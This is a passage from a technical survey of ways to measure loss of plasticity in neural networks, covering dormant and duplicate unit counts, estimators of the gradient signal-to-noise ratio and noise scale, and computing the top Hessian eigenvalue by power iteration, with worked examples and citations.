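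These results show that GraMa is better at choosing which units to reset, which isn't the same as tracking plasticity. In one experiment, a ReLU network learned CIFAR-100 with a new class added every 15 epochs, and its accuracy fell as the fraction of inactive units rose. But accuracy would fall even in a network that had kept all its plasticity, because a problem with more classes is harder. Dohare and colleagues controlled for this by comparing their network with one retrained from scratch on the same classes.

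Researchers have since proposed other counts. *PRIME* (2026), a paper on drone communication networks, describes an earlier method, ReSiN, that counts a unit as silent only if both its activation and its gradient are close to zero. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) proposes another replacement for the dormant count, designed for teams of agents that learn together. Its evidence is again that existing reset methods perform better with the new count than with the old one.

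The table shows how the main rules treat five kinds of unit, given a large sample.

| Unit | Exactly zero | Fires on under 1% of inputs | τ-dormant (τ = 0.025) | GraMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit that never fires | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fires on 0.5% of inputs at 100 times the layer average | Missed | Counted | Missed | Depends on the loss |
| Fires on every input at 1% of the layer average | Missed | Missed | Counted | Depends on the loss |
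| Tanh unit stuck near 1 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Counted |
| Exact copy of a healthy unit | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### What makes units go dormant

Sokar and colleagues found that the share of silent units in DQN rose steadily during training, and ran several experiments to find out why. In one, they trained a convolutional network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs for 100 epochs. The number of silent units fell over time with the true labels, but rose when they reshuffled the labels every 20 epochs, with a sharp jump at each reshuffle.

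Both the inputs and the targets change during reinforcement learning. "The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning" separates their effects by training an agent on a fixed set of recorded games, which keeps the inputs constant while the targets still change with the agent's own predictions. Dormant units kept accumulating. When the targets were also fixed, at random values, the number of dormant units fell. Changing targets therefore seem to be the main cause.

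The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per step in the game. When it was raised from DQN's default of 0.25 to as much as 2, more units also fell silent and the agent's score dropped. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter of its original value reduced the number of silent units and improved the score, though many units stayed silent. The cause may be that a sudden change of targets produces large gradients, and a single large step then pushes a unit's weighted sum below zero for every input. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the experiments don't test it directly.

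Two results in the same paper are reasons not to treat the count as a property of the architecture. Making the layers two or four times wider left the percentage of dormant units about the same. Switching to a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 on the negative side reduced it only slightly, even though such a unit always has some gradient. The second result may reflect the way dormant units are counted as much as the network itself. When a leaky unit's weighted sum is always negative, its output is a hundredth of the size of that sum, which is small enough to count as dormant at the threshold used in these runs, τ = 0.1.

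### Does recycling dormant units restore learning?

If dormant units cause poor learning, repairing them should help. Sokar and colleagues' method, ReDo ("recycling dormant neurons"), checks the network every 1,000 steps in their Atari experiments. It gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the repaired unit doesn't affect the network's predictions at first. The outgoing weights still have a gradient, so they start to grow at the next step, and then the incoming weights can learn too.

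On 17 Atari games, the standard agent's score collapsed as the replay ratio rose, while the agent with ReDo kept its score and even gained from the extra updates. ReDo also beat weight decay and periodically resetting the network's last layer. Recycling the same number of random units, or of the most active ones, instead of dormant units made the agent's performance collapse.

This is good evidence that low-activity units are the right ones to replace, but weaker evidence about dead units, because ReDo worked better with τ = 0.1 than with 0.025 or 0. At τ = 0.1, ReDo also resets units that still produce some output and may still be learning, so part of the gain came from replacing those units.

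In a test close to a probe, the researchers also took an agent with many dormant units and trained its network to reproduce the outputs of a well-performing agent. The network's performance got worse as training went on, while a fresh network improved steadily. But long training also changes other things, including the size of the weights, so the comparison can't show that dormant units caused the difference.

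Recycling dormant units doesn't always help. Units also became dormant in SAC, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots, but ReDo brought no gain there at the usual network size. Sokar and colleagues suspect that the network had spare capacity. When they halved the width of the layers, the average reward on a four-legged robot was 4,472 with ReDo and 3,964 without. At a quarter of the width, it was 2,115 with ReDo and 2,016 without. Both gaps are smaller than the reported margins of error. If they are right about spare capacity, a large network can lose many units with little effect on performance, and the same fraction of dormant units is more worrying in a small one.

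Resetting units hardly helped in the vision transformer of Sun and colleagues. On its feed-forward layers, they tried five settings of continual backpropagation, a method from Dohare and colleagues that keeps resetting a small share of little-used units. Methods that controlled the size of the updates did better. Resetting units doesn't always lower the dormant fraction much either. *Load Balancing Neurons* compared methods on CIFAR-100 with classes added over time, and the network trained with ReDo had a higher dormant fraction than all the others except the untreated baseline.

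### When the count falls as learning starts

A high dormant fraction doesn't always mean that a network has lost its ability to learn. Xu and colleagues trained agents to control simulated bodies from camera images. Early in training, the agents' networks had high dormant fractions and their bodies barely moved. As a one-legged hopper learned to crawl, then stand and finally hop, the fraction dropped sharply while the reward was still close to zero, so here the drop was an earlier sign of success than the reward.

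An agent that lies still also collects nearly identical images, so units that respond to other inputs will look dormant. Some of the drop may therefore come from the agent seeing more varied images rather than from a change in its units. Measuring every checkpoint on the same fixed set of inputs would separate the two effects. This is also good practice in supervised training, where a change of task often changes the inputs.

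### Comparing activation functions

*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* tests how well the count tracks performance across many networks. These were four-layer convolutional networks trained on 20 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each, and they differed in their activation function and its slope for negative inputs. The fraction of dead units correlated with final accuracy at r = −0.51, while gradient size correlated at r = −0.11. Dead units account for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy, and gradient size for about 1%.

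Networks with less than about 8% dead units consistently reached accuracies of 27% to 33%. Above 25% dead units, accuracy fell to 20% or lower. These thresholds are useful for that experiment but don't transfer easily, because the paper defines a dead unit differently for each activation function: an output near zero for ReLU, near 1 or −1 for tanh, and small relative to the batch for leaky ReLU and similar functions. Accuracy is averaged over all 20 tasks after the last one, so it also depends on how much the network forgot. The correlation is across different networks, so it doesn't show that a particular network's accuracy will fall when its count of dead units rises. In other settings, the relationship between dead units and plasticity can reverse.

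The paper also reports failures that counting dead units does not detect. Accuracy was best with a negative slope between about 0.6 and 0.9. With slopes near zero, about 45% of units were inactive. As the slope approached 1, few units were dead, but accuracy still fell and the top Hessian eigenvalue spiked sharply.

A second experiment tested whether units recover after a disturbance. Every ten epochs, the researchers multiplied the weighted sums in all units by a factor between 0.25 and 2 for one epoch. They called a unit saturated if the slope of its activation function at its weighted sum was below 0.001. After the shock, the saturated fraction failed to recover in about 13% of cases for leaky ReLU and its close relatives, about 50% for sigmoid and tanh, and 49% for smooth functions such as ELU, which flatten out for very negative inputs.

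The researchers could partly predict the failure rate without training a network. They calculated each activation function's dead band, the share of the input range from −100 to 100 where its slope is below 0.001. The width of this band correlated with the failure rate at r = 0.84. The activation function therefore affects both how many units stop learning and how likely they are to start again.

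### Units that are copies of each other

If two units in a layer have the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights, they produce the same output on every input and get the same error signal. Their gradients are therefore the same, and they remain identical after every update. A layer of 256 units that consists of 128 such pairs has no dead units and a healthy gradient, but it can compute only what a layer of 128 units could.

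Joudaki and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the weights may differ as long as certain sums of weights between groups of duplicates match. The trap holds for plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam if the optimiser's running averages are also identical for the copies. Weight decay breaks the symmetry in some cases. Dropout also breaks it, because switching off random units during training treats the copies differently.

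They checked the result by training networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, doubling their width by copying every unit, and training for another 500 epochs. With plain gradient descent or Adam, the copies stayed together, and the wide network could still do no more than the narrow one. In fully connected networks, adding noise of about 1% of the gradient's size for a single step was enough to make the copies start separating. In vision transformers, small disturbances also separated the copies, but the network didn't move far from its original state.

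Duplicate units can arise in ordinary training without anyone copying them. Joudaki and colleagues trained four types of network on 40 tasks, each with five classes from Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. Training accuracy fell as dead units, duplicate units or both accumulated, depending on the type of network. Normalisation layers reduced both. These natural duplicates are only approximate, so the proof doesn't guarantee that they stay together, and the paper leaves open how stable they are.

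Joudaki and colleagues call two units duplicates if their outputs over the sample have a cosine similarity above 0.95. This test can wrongly flag unrelated ReLU units, because their outputs are never negative. For example, two unrelated units whose outputs each have mean 5 and standard deviation 1 have a cosine similarity of about 25/26, or 0.96. Subtracting each unit's mean first turns the cosine similarity into a correlation, which is close to zero for these two units and still 1 for true copies.

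## Estimating the gradient signal-to-noise ratio

A network with no dead or duplicate units can still learn slowly if its gradient is mostly noise. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio compares the size of the true gradient with the size of the noise. It is harder to estimate than the fraction of dead units, because training only produces mini-batch gradients, which are longer on average than the true gradient.

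### Three forms of the same comparison

The ratio divides the squared length of the true gradient by the variance of the mini-batch gradient:

SNR = ‖g‖² / (σ²/B)

Gradient reliability, a form that Wang and colleagues use, puts the same comparison on a scale from 0 to 1:

R = ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + σ²/B)

The denominator of R is the average squared length of a mini-batch gradient, so R is the share of that squared length that comes from signal.

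The gradient noise scale leaves out the batch size:

B₀ = σ² / ‖g‖²

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, used B₀, the batch size at which gradient signal and noise are equal, to predict how large a batch can get before extra examples bring little benefit. In language models, B₀ is usually measured in tokens rather than examples.

Any of the three gives the other two once the batch size is known:

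SNR = B / B₀ and R = SNR / (1 + SNR) = B / (B + B₀)

| SNR | R | Noise scale B₀ if B = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 2,560 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 256 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 26 |

SNR and R depend on the batch size, so two papers can report different values for the same network. Quadrupling the batch size, for example, quadruples the SNR.

### The largest useful step

The descent inequality from the first section guarantees that the loss falls on average if

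η < (2/β) · R

Noise multiplies the step-size limit by R, from 2/β to 2R/β. The guaranteed average decrease in loss is largest at half the limit, η = R/β, where it equals R‖g‖²/(2β). At R = 0.2, both this step size and the guaranteed decrease are a fifth of what they would be with an exact gradient.

In *No More Pesky Learning Rates*, Schaul, Zhang and LeCun (2012) derived this best step for a simple model in which each example's loss is a parabola with the same curvature h but a different minimum. For one parameter and one example per step, the best step is (1/h) · E[g]²/E[g²], where g is the gradient of a single example. This is R/β for a batch of one. McCandlish and colleagues reached the same form for a whole network and any batch size, assuming equal curvature in all directions.

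Schaul and colleagues also tried their rule on a one-dimensional problem whose target jumped every 300 steps. While the target was fixed, the step size shrank roughly in proportion to 1/t. It grew again soon after each jump, because the parameter was far from the new minimum and the examples' gradients pointed the same way. A network that keeps its plasticity should show a similar rise in R when its task changes.

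### Why the gradient's length is not enough under Adam

Plain gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradient's length, so a short gradient slows it down. Wang and colleagues tested this with their Fashion-MNIST probe, ranking pairs of checkpoints by how much one step of gradient descent would help. The squared gradient length ranked 96.5% of pairs correctly, and R alone ranked 95.0% correctly.

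The length of the gradient has little effect on Adam's updates. If every gradient becomes 100 times smaller, so do Adam's running average of gradients and the square root of its running average of squared gradients. Their ratio, and so the update, stays the same unless the gradients are so small that the constant in the denominator matters. The signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change either.

The size of Adam's average update depends on reliability instead. As *MaxVA* (2020), a paper on adaptive step sizes, explains, Adam's two averages estimate the mean of the gradient and the mean of its square, provided that the distribution of gradients stays constant over the averages' memory. Take a single parameter whose true gradient is gᵢ and whose mini-batch gradient has variance sᵢ². The average update then has a size of about

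η |gᵢ| / √(gᵢ² + sᵢ²) = η √Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is the reliability of that one parameter's gradient.

Adam also keeps updating the weights when the gradient contains no signal. With the default decay rate of 0.9, its running average of the gradients retains about 5% of the mini-batch variance, so pure noise still produces updates of about 0.23η per parameter, in random directions. The weights then change at a steady pace without the network learning anything.

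The gradient's length can be a misleading sign of whether a network can still learn. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* found almost no correlation between gradient size and accuracy, and notes that gradients can be small in a well-adapted network at a flat minimum and large in a failing network with high curvature. Baveja and colleagues compared a network with batch normalisation and weight decay, which lost its trainability, with one whose training penalised drift away from the initial distribution of weights, which went on learning. The gradient's length decreased in both networks, but faster in the one that went on learning.

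### The noise inside a mini-batch gradient

Most training code already logs the length of the mini-batch gradient, and it is tempting to use its square in place of ‖g‖². But noise adds to this square, as it did in the derivation of the descent inequality:

E‖ĝ‖² = ‖g‖² + σ²/B

Dividing the mini-batch gradient's squared length by σ²/B therefore gives 1 + SNR on average. A pure-noise gradient gives a ratio of about 1, which can be mistaken for equal signal and noise.

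Suppose the measured ‖ĝ‖² is 0.05, the gradient variance σ² is 10 and the batch size is 256. The noise term is 10/256, or about 0.039, which leaves about 0.011 for the signal. The table compares the naive and corrected values, with a curvature bound of β = 20.

| Quantity | Naive | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| ‖g‖² | 0.05 | 0.011 |
| SNR | 1.28 | 0.28 |
| R | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Noise scale B₀ | 200 | 914 |
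| Step limit (2/β)R | 0.056 | 0.022 |

Without noise, the step limit would be 2/20 = 0.1. Noise lowers it to 0.022, but the naive estimate is 0.056, so a step size of 0.04 would look safe even though it is almost twice the real limit.

Baveja and colleagues replace R with SNR in the step-size limit, which is a good approximation only when noise dominates. With the naive ratio, their version gives a limit of 0.128, which is higher than the limit for an exact gradient. They report that their ratio stays near 1 early in training. They define it with the true gradient, but their formula for the combined step-size limit uses the mini-batch gradient. If they also used the mini-batch gradient to measure the ratio, pure noise would give a value near 1.

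### Estimating signal and noise separately

The most direct way to remove the bias is to compute the gradient of each example in a batch. If these gradients are g₁ to g_B and their mean is ĝ, then

σ² ≈ (1/(B − 1)) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − ĝ‖²

‖g‖² ≈ ‖ĝ‖² − σ²/B

Baveja and colleagues compute the variance this way at regular intervals, looping over the 256 examples of a batch. The loop takes 256 small backward passes instead of one large one, which uses a GPU inefficiently. It doesn't have to store 256 gradients, because the sum in the first formula equals Σ‖gᵢ‖² − B‖ĝ‖², which requires only the squared length of each gradient and a running sum of the gradients. The method doesn't suit networks with batch normalisation, where each example's output depends on the rest of the batch, so no example has a gradient of its own.

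Several independent mini-batches avoid this problem and need no special code. The noise in one mini-batch is unrelated to the noise in another, so it averages out of their dot product:

E[ĝ₁ · ĝ₂] = ‖g‖²

The average dot product between gradients from each pair of mini-batches estimates the signal. Dividing it by the gradients' average squared length gives an estimate of R. With eight mini-batches, this takes eight ordinary backward passes and enough memory to store eight gradients.

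McCandlish and colleagues give an equivalent formula that needs only lengths. It uses the average squared length for a small batch of b examples and the squared length for a large batch of B examples:

‖g‖² ≈ (B‖ĝ_B‖² − b‖ĝ_b‖²) / (B − b)

σ² ≈ (‖ĝ_b‖² − ‖ĝ_B‖²) / (1/b − 1/B)

This takes almost no extra computation when several GPUs train one network together. Each GPU computes a gradient from its own examples, and the GPUs then average their gradients, so the code only has to record the gradients' lengths before and after averaging. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method on four or eight GPUs to record the noise scale in 433 training runs of image classifiers, language models and image generators.

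A third option is to compute the gradient on a large reference batch and treat it as the true one. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 examples for this and estimated the average squared length from separate mini-batches. The gradient from a reference batch of M examples still contains noise of σ²/M. In the worked example, this noise is 0.001 for 10,000 examples, which inflates the signal by about 9%. For 100 examples it is 0.1, nine times the signal. Subtracting σ²/M corrects the estimate on average.

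No correction is necessary if the training set is small and the aim is only to fit it, as in the random-label experiments, because the gradient over the whole set is then the true gradient. Mini-batch gradients are also less noisy, because a batch drawn without repeats has a gradient variance of about σ²(1/B − 1/D), where D is the size of the set. With 256 examples from a set of 1,280, the variance is 20% lower than σ²/B.

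Adam's running averages give a rougher estimate with almost no extra computation. The sum of the squares of its average gradient over all parameters, divided by the sum of its average squared gradients, is close to R. Pure noise gives about 0.05 rather than 0, for the reason described above. The estimate is also wrong just after a sudden change of task, because the average of squares still reflects the old gradients.

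### How noisy the estimates are

An estimate of the signal is often a small difference between two larger numbers, so it can be negative. If the noise spreads evenly over d directions, the dot product of two mini-batch gradients has a standard deviation of about (σ²/B)/√d even with no signal. With d = 100, a true SNR of 0.05 would give a negative estimate about a third of the time.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found that some individual estimates of ‖g‖² were negative for OLMo language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They compared batches of 1 and 64 examples and averaged over 4,096 batches at each checkpoint. Setting each negative estimate to zero before averaging would bias the result upwards, so it is better to average first. They also report a confidence interval for the noise scale. For its lower end, they divide the lower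 end of the interval for σ² by the upper end of the interval for ‖g‖². For its upper end, they divide the upper end for σ² by the lower end for ‖g‖².

McCandlish and colleagues recommend averaging the signal and the noise separately and then dividing, because an average of noisy ratios is biased even when the signal and noise estimates are unbiased. During training, both they and Aach and colleagues use running averages over many steps, which works while the task stays the same. With the decay rate of 0.995 that Aach and colleagues use for image models, the average covers about the last 200 measurements, so early readings on a new task would mostly describe the old one. To measure plasticity, it is better to freeze a checkpoint and compute fresh mini-batch gradients on the new task.

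### One ratio per layer

A single ratio for the whole network sums signal and noise over all parameters, so the layers with the largest gradients determine it. Suppose one layer has a signal of 1 and a noise of 100, and another has a signal of 0.1 and a noise of 0.1. Their ratios are 0.01 and 1, but the combined ratio is 0.011, which hides the healthy layer. A layer with a strong signal can also hide one that receives only noise.

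The estimators above work for a single layer if the sums include only that layer's parameters, and this needs no extra backward passes. Schaul and colleagues proposed separate step sizes for blocks of parameters as a compromise between one global step size, which is easy to estimate, and one per parameter, which isn't.

Baveja and colleagues compared each layer's effective step size with a limit that combines noise and curvature. The first layer often exceeded its limit while the deeper layers stayed within theirs, and the result for the whole network closely followed the first layer's. Adjusting each layer's learning rate separately gave clearly higher accuracy than adjusting one rate for the whole network.

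For Adam, one could also compute the ratio on gradients after Adam's rescaling, since these determine the update. McCandlish and colleagues tried this and got mixed results.

### When to take the reading

A low ratio is normal late in training. As a network approaches a minimum, the average gradient shrinks while the gradients of individual examples still differ. In McCandlish and colleagues' image classifiers, the noise scale averaged over a run was 5 to 18 times its early value. For MNIST, it rose from 50 to 900. A healthy network at the end of a task can therefore have a much lower SNR than a damaged one at the start.

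The inequality also shows what to expect once the loss has levelled off. If the loss no longer changes on average, the progress and penalty terms are equal. For a bowl-shaped loss with the same curvature β in every direction, that happens when

R = ηβ/2

On a plateau, the ratio mostly reflects the step size. With η = 0.001 and β = 20, R is 0.01 whether or not the network could learn another task. McCandlish and colleagues tested this by changing the learning rate, the batch size or both partway through training, so that the learning rate divided by the batch size fell to a sixteenth of its earlier value. The noise scale rose sixteenfold, then returned to roughly its earlier value when they restored the settings. The same happened with an image classifier trained by plain gradient descent and with a language model trained by Adam.

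Aach and colleagues found that increasing the learning rate of their language models by factors of 8 and 16 changed the noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. But with a well-chosen learning rate for each batch size, runs followed similar paths even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16. At the same training loss, language models with 22 million and 1 billion parameters also had about the same noise scale.

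Two readings are therefore comparable only if they come from the same task, learning rate and batch size, and preferably from a similar loss. The natural time to measure is the start of a new task, with a fresh network on the same data for comparison. The very first step can still mislead because, after a change of labels, the gradients from different examples probably all push against the old, confident predictions. This gives a strong common signal even if the network can't learn the new labels. It helps to measure again once the loss has dropped to that of a uniform guess, which is roughly where a fresh network starts.

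The opposite problem arises at the end of a random-label task, once the network has memorised every label. The gradients of the individual examples are then also close to zero, so the ratio is one tiny number divided by another.

### How far to trust the absolute value

The noise scale has been tested most thoroughly as a predictor of the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches help much less. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale usually matched the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, across tasks ranging from digit recognition to the video game Dota 2.

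The noise scale has predicted the critical batch size less accurately in recent work on language models. Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size by training copies of a checkpoint at different batch sizes for 2 billion tokens each. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude too low, and for the 7-billion-parameter model it didn't follow the same trend. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a paper on training software for language models, concludes that the noise scale is a useful intuition but not an exact estimator. Aach and colleagues found smaller errors. In their tests, the noise scale was too low for language and image generation and too high for image classification. They suggest that Merrill and colleagues used a looser definition of the critical batch size, which would explain part of the difference.

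One likely reason for the errors is that the noise scale gives all directions equal weight. In the fuller formula of McCandlish and colleagues, the curvature in each direction determines how much its noise counts:

tr(HΣ) / (gᵀHg)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Noise in a flat direction barely changes the loss, but it counts fully in σ². The two formulas agree only if the curvature is the same in every direction, which it isn't in real networks. The step limit (2/β)R has a related weakness, because it treats every direction as if it had the highest curvature.

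None of these runs trained a network on a series of changing tasks, so they test the estimator but not its link to plasticity. They show that a fixed threshold, such as R below 0.1, is unlikely to carry over from one kind of network to another.

### Too much noise or too little

Researchers have linked plasticity loss to both more and less gradient noise. Baveja and colleagues hold that too much noise stalls learning. They trained a small network on 40 random-label tasks with weight decay, and its effective step size rose gradually from task to task. More and more steps exceeded the noise limit, and accuracy fell even though the curvature signal stayed steady. The gradient didn't have to get noisier for this to happen, because a growing step size is enough to cross a fixed limit.

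Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, proved that mini-batch sampling alone can stop a network from recovering. Their network has two ReLU units and two-dimensional inputs. The first task makes the units point in nearly the same direction, and the second rewards them for pointing in different directions. Exact duplicates were a problem even without noise, but these units differ slightly, so the exact gradient can still separate them. With a weight decay of 0.05, this takes about 8.5% of the time spent on the first task.

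Training with mini-batches can fail for far longer. Only inputs that activate exactly one of the two units push them apart. These inputs make up a fraction δ/π of the data, where δ is the angle between the units, and weight decay shrinks δ exponentially during the first task. All other inputs tend to move the units closer together. In a simulation, training with the exact gradient solved the second task, while four runs with batches of 16 never sampled a useful input and stayed at a loss of about 0.6. The batch size needed for recovery grows exponentially with the length of the first task. The proof covers only about 1% of random initialisations of this small network, so it shows that the failure is possible but not that it is common.

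The estimators can also miss the useful signal in this case. At an angle of 0.001 radians, about one input in 3,100 carries that signal. A sample of 1,024 inputs has a 72% chance of containing none of these inputs, and a ratio computed from a sample without them would not show that the network could still learn the task. A larger sample is more likely to include them.

Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, linked plasticity loss to too little gradient noise. They repeated Ash and Adams's experiment with an 18-layer network, training it on half of the CIFAR-10 images and then on all of them, and again found lower test accuracy than when they trained from scratch. They conjecture that the first stage teaches the network to ignore irrelevant features such as background patterns. These features would otherwise add noise to the gradients,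 and that noise helps the network escape narrow minima that generalise badly. To test this, they made the learning rate ten times larger in the second stage, which amplifies whatever noise remains, and the accuracy gap became much smaller. This evidence is indirect, because a larger learning rate also changes many other things.

The two claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of plasticity. Berariu and colleagues studied networks that can still reduce their training error to zero but generalise less well, whereas Baveja and colleagues studied the ability to fit the training data. Baveja and colleagues list reduced gradient noise as one proposed explanation for loss of trainability, although Berariu and colleagues proposed it to explain worse generalisation. A high ratio is therefore a good sign for trainability, but it doesn't rule out worse generalisation.

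### Interference between examples

The ratio depends on how well the examples' gradients agree on average, but not on the pattern of agreement. Lyle and colleagues examine that pattern with a matrix of cosines. For a sample of k examples with gradients g₁ to g_k, the entry for examples i and j is

C[i, j] = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖)

If an entry is positive, a small gradient step that lowers the loss on one example also lowers it on the other. If the entry is negative, the step raises the loss on the other example, which is called interference. If it is near zero, the step hardly changes the other example's loss. Examples that form a block of strongly positive or negative entries have gradients that lie almost along one line.

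If all the gradients have the same length, the ratio follows from the average cosine c between different examples:

SNR = B · c / (1 − c)

In the worked example, an SNR of 0.28 at a batch size of 256 corresponds to an average cosine of only 0.0011. Very different cosine matrices can have that average. In one network, every pair of examples might have a cosine of about 0.001, so learning one example barely affects the others. Another network with the same SNR might have two equal groups of examples, with cosines of 0.9 within each group and about −0.898 between them. Until that network's gradients change, each step that helps one group hurts the other almost as much.

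Lyle and colleagues compared a network trained by gradient descent on a changing objective with a copy that took random steps of the same length. They computed the matrix for 512 examples, with targets made by randomly perturbing the network's own predictions. Negative entries appeared in the trained network but not in the one that moved at random. The interference therefore seems to come from gradient descent rather than from distance from the initial parameters. When they trained later checkpoints of another network on the probe task, interference between mini-batches also grew as learning slowed.

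They then added layer normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer, to an agent that plays Atari games. In many of the games where this greatly improved the score, the original network's gradients had been strongly correlated, and normalisation weakened the correlation. This evidence is only suggestive, because the scores could have improved for other reasons.

The matrix uses the same per-example gradients as the first estimator, but the code has to store them all to compute the dot products. For 512 examples and a network of a million parameters, that takes about 2 gigabytes. The cosines also don't depend on gradient length, so the lengths should be plotted beside the matrix to show whether a few examples with very large gradients dominate the update.

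## Computing and reading the top Hessian eigenvalue

The step-size limit from the descent inequality, (2/β)·R, depends on gradient noise through R and on curvature through β. The top Hessian eigenvalue, λ₁, is the usual estimate of β. It takes a few lines of code to compute, but it depends on the loss, the step size and the scale of the weights as well as the state of the network, so two healthy networks can have values that differ by a factor of a hundred.

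### Why steps above 2/λ₁ diverge

Take a loss with one parameter, L(x) = ½ax², where a is the curvature. Its gradient is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηaxₜ = (1 − ηa)xₜ

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. If η is below 2/a, this factor lies between −1 and 1 and the distance shrinks. If η is above 2/a, the factor is below −1, so each step jumps over the minimum and lands farther away on the other side.

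A quadratic loss with many parameters splits into separate problems of this kind, one along each eigenvector of the Hessian, with the eigenvalue in place of a. The most curved direction diverges first, so the limit on η for the whole network is 2/λ₁. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with eigenvalues of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.8 in the steep direction and by 0.91 in the flat one, so both displacements shrink. At η = 0.11, the factor in the steep direction is −1.2, so gradient descent diverges there while still converging in the flat one.

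The steep direction therefore slows learning in all the others. At η = 0.09, halving the distance to the minimum in the flat direction takes about 7 steps. If the larger eigenvalue were 2,000 instead of 20, η would have to stay below 0.001, and the same progress would take about 700 steps. This is the main reason to expect a link between sharpness and plasticity.

### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

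The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, which would fill about 4 terabytes. The algorithms for λ₁ never need the whole matrix. They only need its product with a given vector v. Entry i of that product is the sum over j of (∂gⱼ/∂θᵢ)vⱼ, and because v is fixed, this is the derivative of the dot product gᵀv:

Hv = ∇(gᵀv)

The code computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v and differentiates the result to get a Hessian-vector product. This typically takes two or three times as much compute as an ordinary gradient.

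Another way is to compare the gradients at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ (g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)) / 2ε

The finite-difference method needs no second differentiation, but its result depends on the step size ε. If ε is too small, rounding errors dominate, and if it is too large, the loss is no longer quadratic over the step. On a ReLU network, the result can also differ from that of differentiating twice, which ignores the kink in the ReLU, while a finite step can push some examples across it.

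### Power iteration

Power iteration finds an eigenvalue with nothing but these products:

1. Draw a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute Hv and record the estimate ρ = vᵀHv.
3. Replace v with Hv/‖Hv‖ and return to step 2, until ρ settles.

The starting vector is a mixture of eigenvectors. Each multiplication by H stretches every component by its own eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue gradually takes over. The matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]], for example, has an eigenvalue of 3 in the direction (1, 1) and an eigenvalue of 1 in the direction (1, −1). Starting from (1, 0), power iteration gives:

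| Product number | Direction of v | Estimate ρ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (5, 4) | 2.976 | 0.024 |
| 4 | (14, 13) | 2.997 | 0.003 |

After the first steps, the error falls about ninefold per product, because it depends on the square of the components' ratio, which is multiplied by λ₂/λ₁ = 1/3 each time. The estimate is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it can't exceed λ₁, and stopping early gives a value that is too low. The estimate would stay at 1 if the starting vector were (1, −1), but a random start makes this very unlikely.

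When the two largest eigenvalues are close together, ρ climbs slowly and may seem to have settled when it hasn't. The length of Hv − ρv is a better guide to when to stop, because some eigenvalue always lies within that distance of ρ. At the third product in the table, this length is 0.22, well above the true error of 0.024. A reasonable rule is to stop when the length falls below about 5% of ρ, or after 100 products.

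Baveja and colleagues give about 100 iterations per estimate in their appendix. That takes as much compute as 200 to 300 training steps, or about 5% extra if the measurement happens every 5,000 steps. Probing a checkpoint takes far more. Their main text describes a method that uses less compute per estimate, with a single Hessian-vector product at every training step. This can work if the code reuses the vector from the previous step, since the top direction usually changes slowly. After a sudden change of task, though, the old vector may point the wrong way and the estimate will lag.

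### Negative eigenvalues

Power iteration converges to the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative. The matrix [[−1, 4], [4, −1]] has eigenvalues 3 and −5, and power iteration returns −5. Code that reports ‖Hv‖ instead of ρ would return 5, which looks like a valid sharpness. A negative eigenvalue means that the slope gets steeper on the way down, so it doesn't limit the step size in the way a positive one does. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines sharpness as the largest positive eigenvalue. Running power iteration again on H + 5I finds this eigenvalue and only requires adding 5v to each product Hv. The shifted matrix has eigenvalues 8 and 0, so power iteration returns 8, and subtracting 5 gives 3.

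This problem is most likely just after a change of labels, which is when someone studying plasticity will want a reading. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, split the Hessian of one example into two parts:

JᵀCJ + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇²zₖ

Here zₖ is the network's raw score for class k, J holds the first derivatives of the scores, pₖ is the predicted probability, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The matrix C = diag(p) − ppᵀ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. The first part has no negative eigenvalues, but the second can have both positive and negative ones.

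A network that has memorised the old labels is confidently wrong about many of the new ones. Its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so C is almost zero, while pₖ − yₖ is close to 1 or −1 for the two classes involved. The second part then makes up nearly the whole Hessian. In a plain ReLU network, each score is linear in the weights of any one layer as long as no unit switches on or off. The diagonal of the second part is therefore zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero, and the one with the largest magnitude may be positive or negative.

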